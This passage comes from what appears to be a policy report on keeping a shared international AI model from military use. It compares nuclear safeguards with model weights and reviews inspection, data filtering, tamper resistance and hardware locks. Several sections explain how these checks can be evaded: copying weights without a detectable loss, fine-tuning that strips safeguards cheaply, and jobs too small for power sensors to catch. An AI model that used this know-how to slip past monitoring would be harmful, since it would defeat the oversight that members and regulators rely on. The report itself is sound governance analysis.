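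### How the suppliers responded

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the test. It formally ended that cooperation in May 1976, after talks on stronger safeguards failed, according to David Martin, writing for a Canadian campaign group. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that the Soviet Union then supplied some of what Canada had withheld.

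The United States moved more slowly. In August 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* argued that Washington had to raise the heavy water with India, because silence would undermine the principle it wanted other countries to accept. But the paper advised waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur, a power station that used American fuel. The United States stopped nuclear exports to India a few years later.

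CIRUS kept running until 2010. It produced about 4 to 7 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, according to NTI's *India Nuclear Overview*. Canada could stop supplying India, but it could not shut down a reactor that was already there. Similarly, Meta could not disable copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

The suppliers had more success changing the terms for future buyers. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", then approved secret talks among the main exporters. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how seven countries, including the Soviet Union and a reluctant France, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

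The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that it stays peaceful, published the group's guidelines in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The guidelines require buyers to explicitly rule out uses that would result in "any nuclear explosive device". This wording ended the argument about peaceful explosions, since inspectors no longer needed to know what an explosion was for.

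The guidelines also require IAEA safeguards on the reactors, fuel and other items on an agreed list. For the most sensitive plants, such as those that reprocess fuel, the safeguards extend to any plant of the same type that the buyer builds within an agreed period. The exporters included this rule because a buyer could copy an imported plant. A joint AI project would need a similar rule for models that members fine-tune or distil from the shared one.

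At first the safeguards covered only what a country had imported, so it could run a separate plant of its own without inspection. A 1978 American law made the United States seek "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same policy in 1992, after the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme.

The guidelines are voluntary, and in September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from some of them at the request of President George W. Bush's administration. India had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and still had not signed the NPT. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, Bush wanted civil nuclear cooperation with India as part of a broader partnership. Members of a joint AI project might likewise forgive a breach by a state they later needed.

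The NPT is also narrower than a civilian-only limit. It bars most of its members from having nuclear explosives but allows some military uses of nuclear energy, such as powering submarines with reactors.

### How inspectors look for missing plutonium

Under safeguards, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Its operators keep accounts, and IAEA inspectors check them against their own measurements. For each site and period they calculate:

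material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 30. It should then hold 220. If inspectors find only 212, then 8 kilograms are missing. The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. CIRUS took between one and two years to produce that much.

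In practice, measurements are imprecise. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Canada's nuclear regulator saw this problem in India in 1972, judging in an opinion quoted in Schneider's second cable that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap or processing waste.

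Inspectors therefore supplement accounts with seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, which show whether anyone has opened or moved something since it was last measured. They also look for unusual operation, such as removing fuel from a reactor early, which wastes fuel but yields plutonium better suited to bombs. After the 1974 test, a State Department (1974) cable from Ottawa reported that Canadian inspectors knew of several fuel bundles that had left a power reactor in Rajasthan unusually early. The inspectors privately believed that this reactor had added to India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium, though the president of the Canadian company involved had publicly denied that the reactor could have supplied the test. Outsiders could not settle the matter because they lacked full accounts.

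Inspection also has to be quick enough for other governments to respond. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium within one month if it has been separated, and within three months if it is still in used fuel. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was both a success and a failure. Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers to limit its nuclear programme and allow extensive inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that IAEA reports confirmed Iran's compliance at first. Even governments that deeply distrusted Iran could know that it was keeping the agreement. The United States still withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began to reduce its compliance.

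IAEA inspectors failed to detect the secret nuclear programme that Iran started around the end of the 1990s. They found violations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the programme in 2002. Material accounting covers declared sites, so it can miss undeclared ones. The agency also cannot punish violators. Wasil and colleagues explain that it reports to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions.

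### Why the accounts would still balance after a theft of weights

A joint AI project could try to copy nuclear safeguards by declaring where each copy of its model is and sending inspectors to check, but it would face difficulties at almost every step.

| Step | Plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the stock | Kilograms at named sites | Copies on named computers |
| Check the balance | Diverted material leaves a gap | A copied file leaves the original in place |
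| Watch the store | Seals, cameras and radiation detectors | Guards, access records and limits on network traffic |
| Set the amount that matters | About 8 kilograms for a first bomb, and more for each further one | One copy, which its holder can duplicate |
| Detect the loss in time | Weeks or months | Minutes to copy, perhaps a day to fine-tune |

The second step is the most serious. An inspector who counts a ministry's authorised copies of the model will get the right number even if an official has secretly made another. Nothing is missing, so the ministry has no loss to explain. Unlike nuclear material, a hidden copy also gives off no radiation that an inspector could detect.

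A monthly IAEA-style inspection would come far too late to stop someone from copying a shared AI model. If the model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A network link that carries ten billion bits a second can transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The file also fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket.

If the project kept the weights in its own data centre, it could slow a thief down by limiting the capacity of the link to the outside. If members asked a million questions a day and the average answer took up 4,000 bytes, the answers would total 4 gigabytes a day. At that rate, copying out 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take 250 days. The project would still need guards to search people for drives, just as nuclear sites need guards. Limiting the link is the nearest equivalent to a seal on a container,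 but it works only with hosted access. Once a member had its own copy, the project would have to watch every link and drive at that member's data centre.

The lesson from the wording of the 1978 guidelines applies better to AI models. A ban on "military purposes" would invite the kind of argument that Canada and the United States had with India. A rule against having copies on a defence ministry's computers would be clearer, because it concerns where the model is rather than how somebody intends to use it. Inspectors would still need access to the ministry's building to check that the rule was being followed.

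### Counting chips instead of copies

Supporters of AI agreements can reasonably reply that although weights are easy to hide, the chips that run them are physical, expensive and specialised, and few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, and a diverted chip would be missing from its declared location.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says secret data centres are hard to find and recommends tracking the chips instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how inspectors might follow random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already in use would be harder to track, though inspectors might be able to locate many of them and identify their owners.

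Inspectors could also check what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. Devices vetted by all sides could record samples of the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. If the chips used more power than the declared work required, or the work ran more slowly than expected, the operator might also be running something else.

These methods suit a ban on large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a ban under a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Runs below 10²² would need no approval or monitoring. Such a system could give members of a joint project some assurance that none of them was secretly training a large military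 model from scratch.

A member that already had the shared model would not need a large run. The fine-tuning behind ChatBIT took roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than an eight-hundredth of the lower threshold. Even a trillion-parameter model would stay below it, if the agreement counted fine-tuning separately from the original training:

10²² operations ÷ (6 × 10¹² operations per token) ≈ 1.7 billion tokens

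That is about fifteen times the amount of military text that the South Korean SALUTE team collected for its defence model. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, not military use, so this gap is not a flaw in their thresholds. A lower threshold would catch more fine-tuning, but inspectors would also have to examine many ordinary projects at universities and companies.

Power sensors would have trouble detecting such a small job. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model on 150 million tokens, the amount assumed for ChatBIT, would take about 2,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day, so the job would use less than 1 per cent of one day's capacity. An operator could blame a discrepancy of that size on failed jobs or faulty chips, much as the operator of a reprocessing plant could blame one on scrap.

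Running the finished model for a small staff would take even less equipment. The sixteen Nvidia H100 chips that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 would fill two servers and have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the one-terabyte model. An inspector looking for undeclared data centres with thousands of chips could easily miss two servers on an isolated network.

An army that wanted to give the model to a hundred thousand people would need many more chips, and inspectors might well find them. But the chips would not prove a breach, because a civilian-only limit on one shared model would leave armed forces free to run other models on chips they owned legally. By contrast, a country that has renounced nuclear weapons has no good reason to keep separated plutonium at an army base.

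Inspectors would have to examine a military computer or its traffic to learn which model it was running. The same traffic could contain war plans, so Vaynman and Volpe's trade-off between detection and secrecy would apply in full. Inspectors could infer little from being refused access, since defence ministries routinely keep foreigners off their networks. Refusal was more informative in India, where the American atomic energy representative began in 1973 to suspect preparations for a nuclear test, partly because the director of the Trombay laboratory would not let him in for an experiment that India's atomic energy commission had approved.

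Members could agree to the AI equivalent of full-scope safeguards, with inspectors monitoring every AI chip in every member state, including the armed forces' chips. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information, but think the risk is justified because they fear human extinction. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow inspection in proportion to the danger they perceive. A government might open its military data centres to inspectors if it feared losing control of AI, but it would be much less likely to do so just to prove that its army was not using a shared model to plan deliveries.

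## Technical attempts to keep a model from being adapted to a forbidden use

A limit built into the model, or into the machines that run it, would depend much less on inspectors. Developers have tried leaving some knowledge out of a model's training, training the model to resist later changes, and encrypting the weights so that only approved hardware can run them. Most research on the first two methods aims to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, especially to make biological weapons, which is a different problem from keeping a government's army from using a model.

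### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers often make a model safer by training it to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can bring it out again. Data filtering instead removes documents before training starts, so the model never learns what they contain.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering weapons-related biology out of training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged any training document containing at least two specialist terms. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder filter used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

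The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing material. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

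The team also found that a filtered model answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a user can supply the missing facts along with the question. A second safeguard, added after the main training, reduced this problem, but no combination they tried withstood both retraining and supplied documents.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps is a modest obstacle in absolute terms. By the same rule of thumb as for ChatBIT, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes:

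6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. The computing required would be almost the same as the estimate for ChatBIT's fine-tuning, and about 1/1,800 of what was needed to train the filtered model.

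Their own experiment used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed virus proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting virus proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model (3 billion parameters). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked on both this study and *Deep Ignorance*, so the low cost estimate does not come from opponents of filtering.

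Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, word fragment by word fragment, from the training of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Its knowledge of biology, which they wanted to keep, was also slightly worse.

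How the cost of reversal grows with model size is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite on one of their main tests. If the share stayed at 1/1,800, reversing the filter in a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $550,000 in computing. That would not be expensive for a defence ministry, though it might be for a criminal group.

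O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much, but they place more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good data. The biology collection they used was part of a set of data and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge might be much harder to gather. This hope is reasonable for pathogens but poor for military knowledge, because an army that wants to retrain the model already has the manuals, maps and maintenance records.

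### Training a model to resist change

Tamper resistance starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. One of the first prominent attempts was TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. If this worked reliably, a joint project could give members the weights and let them fine-tune the model for permitted purposes, while fine-tuning for forbidden ones would fail.

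Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers have usually overcome them within several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a common test. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which have added defences, and tunes each attack to each model. It scores the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answer harmful requests. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities poses little danger.

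At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it also cut that model's general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18, even before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in preliminary tests, two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter.

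Such attacks may also be cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee estimated the cost at a few thousand dollars for Zhipu's model.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards in these tests. A health ministry that adapted a shared model to its patients' records might therefore disable the model's safeguards by accident. If inspectors found a member's copy with its safeguards gone, they could not treat that as proof of a deliberate breach.

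### Tying the weights to approved machines

Encryption restricts where a model can run without changing what it can do. *Tessera* (2026) describes one such design for small devices.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key.
2. The developer then encrypts that key so that only one device can recover it, using a secret number built into the device's chip.
3. When somebody starts the model, a protected part of the chip checks that approved software is asking. If so, it unlocks the weights without showing the key to the rest of the computer.

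An official who copied the encrypted file to an army computer could not use it. Some of the hardware needed for this protection is already on sale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes hardware enclaves, which are protected areas on chips such as Nvidia's H100. The enclaves encrypt data that leaves the processor, and a remote user can check that an enclave is genuine and runs the expected program. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also says that current hardware can protect weights, but that complete control through chips is not yet available for most hardware.

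*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a cheaper kind of lock, which ties a model's operation to characteristics of a particular chip, such as how many clock cycles it needs for arithmetic. The aim is to make the model inconvenient to use on other machines, which might deter a small company but is unlikely to deter a ministry with its own engineers.

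The company Taalas makes chips with one model's weights permanently built in. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that they generate answers about ten times as fast as ordinary AI chips. For a joint project, the bigger advantage would be that inspectors could count the chips and notice if one were stolen, whereas a model file can be copied without anything going missing. Members would need new chips for each new model, which would be expensive but would also let the project withhold new chips from a member.

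Other schemes are mainly proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, with a central or multilateral body deciding whether to issue the key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that tie weights to one device and describes the idea as new, to its authors' knowledge. *Tessera* had described a similar lock four months earlier, a sign of how young the field is.

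A licence could also expire. The machine would stop running the model unless the project renewed its key, perhaps every month, so the supplier could refuse a renewal even after delivering the weights. The machine would need a clock that its owner could not turn back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a research system called Keyfort that includes secure timekeeping and protection against cloning.

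A lock that runs the model only in a secure enclave, under approved software, could prevent fine-tuning if that software only answered questions. This is an advantage over giving members ordinary weights. But the lock could not verify who wrote a question, so an official in a civilian ministry could paste in a request from the army. Answers would also have to leave the enclave to be useful, and a laboratory could collect them to train another model.

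Google DeepMind's paper recommends enclaves as protection against attackers who have broken into a server. A member state, however, would have the server legally, in a building it owned, with laboratories that could take it apart and no deadline. The enclave might protect the model for a long time, but the other members would have no way of knowing when it had failed.

Armies may refuse to use locked models. EdgeRunner AI, which adapted an OpenAI model for American soldiers, argues in *EdgeRunner 20B* that war can destroy a data centre or cut users off from it. A commander with that worry would not want a model that stopped working unless a foreign office renewed its licence. If an unlocked model of similar quality were available, the army would probably choose it, and the locked model would stay civilian because the army did not want it.

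### Why military usefulness is hard to filter out

Filtering training data works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can have durable effects. Filtering works less well on very narrow topics and on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

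Armies mostly want a language model for translation, programming, planning, summarising long documents and analysing images. These are general abilities rather than knowledge of a scientific field or a behavioural tendency, and removing the training data for them would also make the model useless to a hospital. Specialised military and civilian needs overlap too. EdgeRunner AI tested its model on 446 questions for combat medics, but a model for civilian ambulance crews would also need to know how to treat severe bleeding.

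Training a model to refuse military requests would not help much, even if nobody tampered with the model. A logistics officer could ask for a delivery schedule for 400 crates of "parts" without mentioning that they were artillery shells. To refuse this request, the model would also have to refuse similar requests from civilian warehouses.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the models' training data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge. The filter did not stop EdgeRunner AI from turning gpt-oss-20b into a military assistant, EdgeRunner 20B, because OpenAI had designed it for a different danger.

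EdgeRunner 20B tied with GPT-5 in seven of twelve comparisons on military questions, but these ties are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem. On the cyber operations test, at the middle setting, EdgeRunner 20B made about 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, which still counted as a tie because the test had only 142 questions. The company that built the model also wrote the tests and keeps them secret. The evidence that the model kept its general abilities is stronger. In 18 comparisons with the original model on public tests, it did significantly worse in only one, on school mathematics.

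In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons distracts from intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where armed forces already use AI. They point out that commercial models are trained on large amounts of personal information, which could help an army identify and locate people. They propose removing personal data from training and perhaps keeping military systems separate from commercial models altogether.

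Removing personal data from the training data would help protect privacy by stopping a model from reciting what it had learned about a particular person. It would do less to stop targeting, because an intelligence unit can give the model its own intercepted messages and photographs along with its question. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use biology passages supplied to them, and there is no obvious reason a supplied list of telephone calls would be different.

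### Which military abilities might be separable

Some narrower abilities are better candidates for removal. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a way to separate several at once. During training, documents on a sensitive subject always update a small module reserved for that subject, and only sometimes update the rest of the model. The developer can later delete the module, which removes much of the ability. One training run can therefore produce several versions of a model. In their test with five versions, this took a fifth of the compute needed to train all five separately.

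Researchers tested whether deleting a module could remove a model's knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for an organisation's private code. In a model with 800 million parameters, deletion worked about as well as never training on the subject and did little harm to the model's other abilities. The deleted abilities were also hard to restore by retraining on about half a million tokens. The researchers describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with substantially more data or computing. An army could easily collect more data, since the South Korean team behind SALUTE gathered about 107 million tokens of public military text.

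| Military ability | Evidence that developers can separate it | What an army could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge for biological weapons | Good, from O'Brien and colleagues | Retrain cheaply if it has the data |
| Nuclear weapons physics | Some: Roland and colleagues isolated nuclear physics papers | Use its own archives, if it has a weapons programme |
| Attacks on computer systems | Some: Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity papers | Use the model's ordinary programming skill |
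| Code for a particular weapons system | Some, by analogy with Lisp | Train the model on its own code |
| Doctrine and staff procedures | No direct test of removal | Add them from manuals, as two defence teams did |
| Recognition of military vehicles | No test in these studies | Train on its own labelled images |

The cybersecurity result is less reassuring than it looks because Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the text of research papers, not how well it found flaws in programs. Someone who understands software can look for flaws in it without having read much about security, and a capable model may be able to do the same. To remove that ability, a developer might have to make the model worse at programming, which civilian users would notice immediately.

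Nuclear physics is easier to isolate, but removing it would make the model less useful to the engineers who run reactors. A joint project could give them a version that kept the module. The project would still have to keep that version from reaching a weapons laboratory, though it would have fewer users to monitor.

The case for filtering is strongest for biological weapons, but they are the least relevant to a civilian-only limit because international law already bans them. A government that keeps its treaty obligations therefore loses no lawful military use of the model. The abilities that lawful armies want most are either at the bottom of the table, where the army owns the missing data, or too general to appear in the table at all.

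### Recognising a model derived from a shared one

If members cannot prevent adaptation, they might still be able to prove it afterwards by comparing the two models' weights, provided investigators have both sets. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, because large changes damage what the model already knows. When EdgeRunner AI made its training adjustments ten times larger in otherwise similar runs, errors on its combat test rose more than fourfold. A military model that still works well is therefore likely to have weights close to those of its parent.

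If investigators can only ask the model questions, they can look for mistakes or unusual phrases it shares with the original model. Such similarities are weaker evidence than matching weights, as with the Chinese models whose answers named Claude or OpenAI. Distillation makes recognition harder still because the new model's weights don't match the original's.

The number of candidate models is another difficulty. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. It also notes that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release. Investigators can download models from a public website like Hugging Face, but not from an isolated military network.

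An outsider who saw only the army's documents could seldom tell which model wrote a delivery plan or a translated message, and an officer may have edited the text. The developer could train the model to leave a faint statistical pattern in its answers, but a ministry that held the weights could try to remove it with further training.

Tracing would be more useful after a leak. Suppose the project hid a different pattern in the weights it gave each member, and a defector brought out a copy from an army laboratory. The other members could tell whose copy it was if the pattern had survived the army's fine-tuning, which developers cannot yet guarantee. The accused government could still say that someone had stolen the copy from its health ministry.

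## What proposed joint AI projects would let members' militaries do

If technical safeguards cannot keep an army from adapting a shared model, a joint project has to depend on rules about who holds the weights, who votes and what happens to a member that breaks its commitments. Published designs for such projects discuss these matters at length, but few mention members' armed forces, and detailed civilian-only limits are hard to find.

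### What the designs provide

Several designs aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one laboratory, isolated from the internet, be the only institution in the world permitted to train the most advanced models. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium and adds security clearances and strict access policies. Members would share the benefits, at first scientific results such as new medicines and later the economic gains from general-purpose systems.

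An isolated laboratory can publish a cure for a disease without giving anyone the model that found it. To let a member deploy a general-purpose system, however, it would have to send out a copy or provide remote access. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the laboratory check that its early scientific outputs are safe before releasing them, but a safety check would not determine which ministries may use a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that because general-purpose AI is dual-use, a joint developer might find it hard to distribute its systems widely.

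European proposals for a "CERN for AI" leave out CERN's ban on military work. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint published in early 2025 by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, borrows much of its research structure from DARPA. The project would publish the weights of its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to selected firms, and keep the most dangerous models on its own computers. The blueprint has no rule on military use, so any army, including the PLA, could download the early models. The think tank's 2024 report *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, listed "defensive technology programs", such as intelligence gathering, among the project's possible secure work.

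An essay in Chatham House's *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024) discusses a narrower institution that would mainly study AI safety and might not build leading models. The essay does not discuss military use of models, but the question would matter less there because members would receive research and testing tools instead of a general-purpose model.

In a study of Intelsat, Hadshar expects AGI to help with intelligence analysis, cyber operations, drone control and weapons research, and warns that the United States might therefore be reluctant to share it. Hadshar suggests admitting only the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or giving a few founders full access to the technology and later members less. Hadshar also suggests that AI might one day monitor the shared base models to ensure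 that nobody uses them for military purposes. That would amount to a civilian-only limit, but Hadshar does not explain how the monitoring would work and leaves enforcement to future research.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs while the United States gets first access and the largest defence benefit. Members could use a hosted model, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and public agencies, which could then fine-tune them. Inspectors would look for unauthorised copying and for fine-tuning that added dangerous capabilities. Defence ministries are public agencies, and the plan does not exclude them. Belfield rates the partnership as more "peaceful" than a purely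 American or corporate project, but uses the word to mean less likely to cause instability or violent conflict. This differs from the two meanings that Inmarsat's lawyers had earlier given the word.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, has the most detailed voting rules and includes a draft treaty. The treaty has no clause on members' armed forces. The closest provision is the project's promise to members and other states "in good standing" not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or persecute people on its soil. Other states are in good standing if they have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. An army could apparently use the model to defend its own territory but not to invade a neighbour, much as under the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful purposes".

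| Design | Who would hold the weights | Who could use the models | Who would decide | What a breach could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One isolated laboratory | Members would get its results, and later might deploy its systems | Signatory states, under a treaty | Loss of AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| International Center for Future Generations | The public at first, then licensed firms, then only the project | Anyone at first, then the licensed firms' customers, then the project's | A board of member states | Loss of votes or access, then expulsion |
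| Chatham House | Mostly the companies whose models it tested | Safety researchers | Perhaps one vote per state, as at CERN | Not specified |
| Hadshar | Perhaps a few founders | Founders fully, later members less | Weighted votes | Left to future work |
| Belfield | The partnership, and perhaps licensed bodies | Users in member countries | The US government, after consulting allies | No penalty set for military use |
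| Forethought | Nine founders, each with part of the encrypted weights | Members, with restricted access for others in good standing | Weighted votes, 52 per cent American | Whatever two thirds of the votes approve |

The penalties in the table mostly concern other offences. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut off chips to enforce a worldwide ban on training runs outside the project. The International Center for Future Generations would expel members for serious breaches such as unauthorised technology transfer or deliberate obstruction. A health ministry that gave the model to its own country's army might argue that it had transferred nothing abroad.

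There are innocent reasons why these designs say so little about armies. They focus more on the risks that people lose control of AI, that one country dominates the rest, or that Europe falls behind. They are also meant to be acceptable to governments, and Forethought puts political feasibility first among its aims. But a government's lawyers would normally advise that a member may do whatever the rules do not forbid, so a treaty without a military clause would in practice permit most military use.

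### A defence ministry's request under the Forethought design

The nine founders in the Forethought design would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes.

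A founder's defence ministry might ask for a copy of the model, fine-tuned on its own manuals and intelligence reports, to run on an isolated network. An ordinary decision needs more than half the votes. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty at the end of the note keeps the two-thirds vote but does not require separate agreement from the founders.

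| Who is asking | Ordinary decision | Major decision, as the note describes it | Major decision, as the draft treaty words it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | American votes are enough | Needs 14.7 more percentage points and five other founders | Needs 14.7 more points from any voters |
| Germany's defence ministry | Needs American support | Needs the United States, 14.7 more points including Germany's own, and four further founders | Needs the United States and 14.7 more points, including Germany's own |

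The other members together hold 48 per cent of the vote, so they cannot pass anything without the United States. The United States could therefore refuse any other member a military copy under every version of the rules. The choice of rule matters mainly when the Pentagon requests a copy.

If the Pentagon's request counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could approve it even if everyone else objected. If it counted as a major one, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, which the other eight founders' combined 15 points would just cover if all of them agreed. If only five agreed, each holding an average share, the United States would have about 61.4 per cent and need another 5.3 points from elsewhere. The treaty's wording would also allow it to seek all 14.7 points from later investors and countries in good standing, without the other founders' support.

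Intelsat's first rules worked similarly. According to Hadshar, the United States had a majority of the vote but needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. For some, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. In practice, Intelsat's governing committee made most decisions unanimously, so the Pentagon might prefer to negotiate even when it could win a vote.

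The treaty would also have to say how to count shares that carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count left those shares out, the American share of the votes would be:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5 per cent

The United States would then have two thirds of the votes by itself. If only issued shares counted, it would also have two thirds before anyone had bought any of the 23 per cent. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought describes the United States as having 52 per cent of the votes and wants other founders to restrain it.

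Members might also disagree about whether the request was a major decision. The draft treaty lists when to release a model's weights as a major decision, and giving a ministry a copy looks like a release. But the Pentagon could argue that "release" means publication, and that fine-tuning a model already in service is routine customer support. The treaty names nobody to settle this dispute. It leaves every unlisted decision to a simple majority, so the United States could use its 52 per cent to classify its own request as ordinary.

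Even then the Pentagon would need the weights. The project would store these encrypted, with each founder holding a part, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The note does not specify a technique, but a standard one called secret sharing would work. The project would make the encryption key one point on a curve and give each founder a different point on it. With a suitable curve, any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five could learn nothing about the key.

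This would protect a stored copy well. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the founders would already have unlocked them for everyday civilian work. Half of the project's computing would be on American territory, where engineers could perhaps fine-tune the model for military use without asking the founders to unlock the weights again, unless the hardware required fresh approval for each job. The founders could also insist that the Pentagon's copy stop working unless they renewed its licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that a machine can check such a licence offline and receive renewals by physical delivery, so this could work even on an isolated network.

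If the United States took a copy of the model, the other founders could use the data centres' kill switches, which the design makes available to the leaders of all founding states as a guard against an American takeover. Using the switches would cut off hospitals and tax offices along with the army, and would not affect a copy already on a military network. The founders could instead propose a penalty, but the draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, so the United States, unlike Germany, could veto any penalty against itself.

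### Weights for every member, on a promise of civilian use

A project could give every member the model's weights and ask them to promise to use it only for civilian purposes. The best argument for this is that nobody else could switch off a member's copy. A foreign health ministry would have good reason to want that after an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users in June 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research which found that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips in them. For many of the other countries, a model they can download is one of the few ways to get AI they control.

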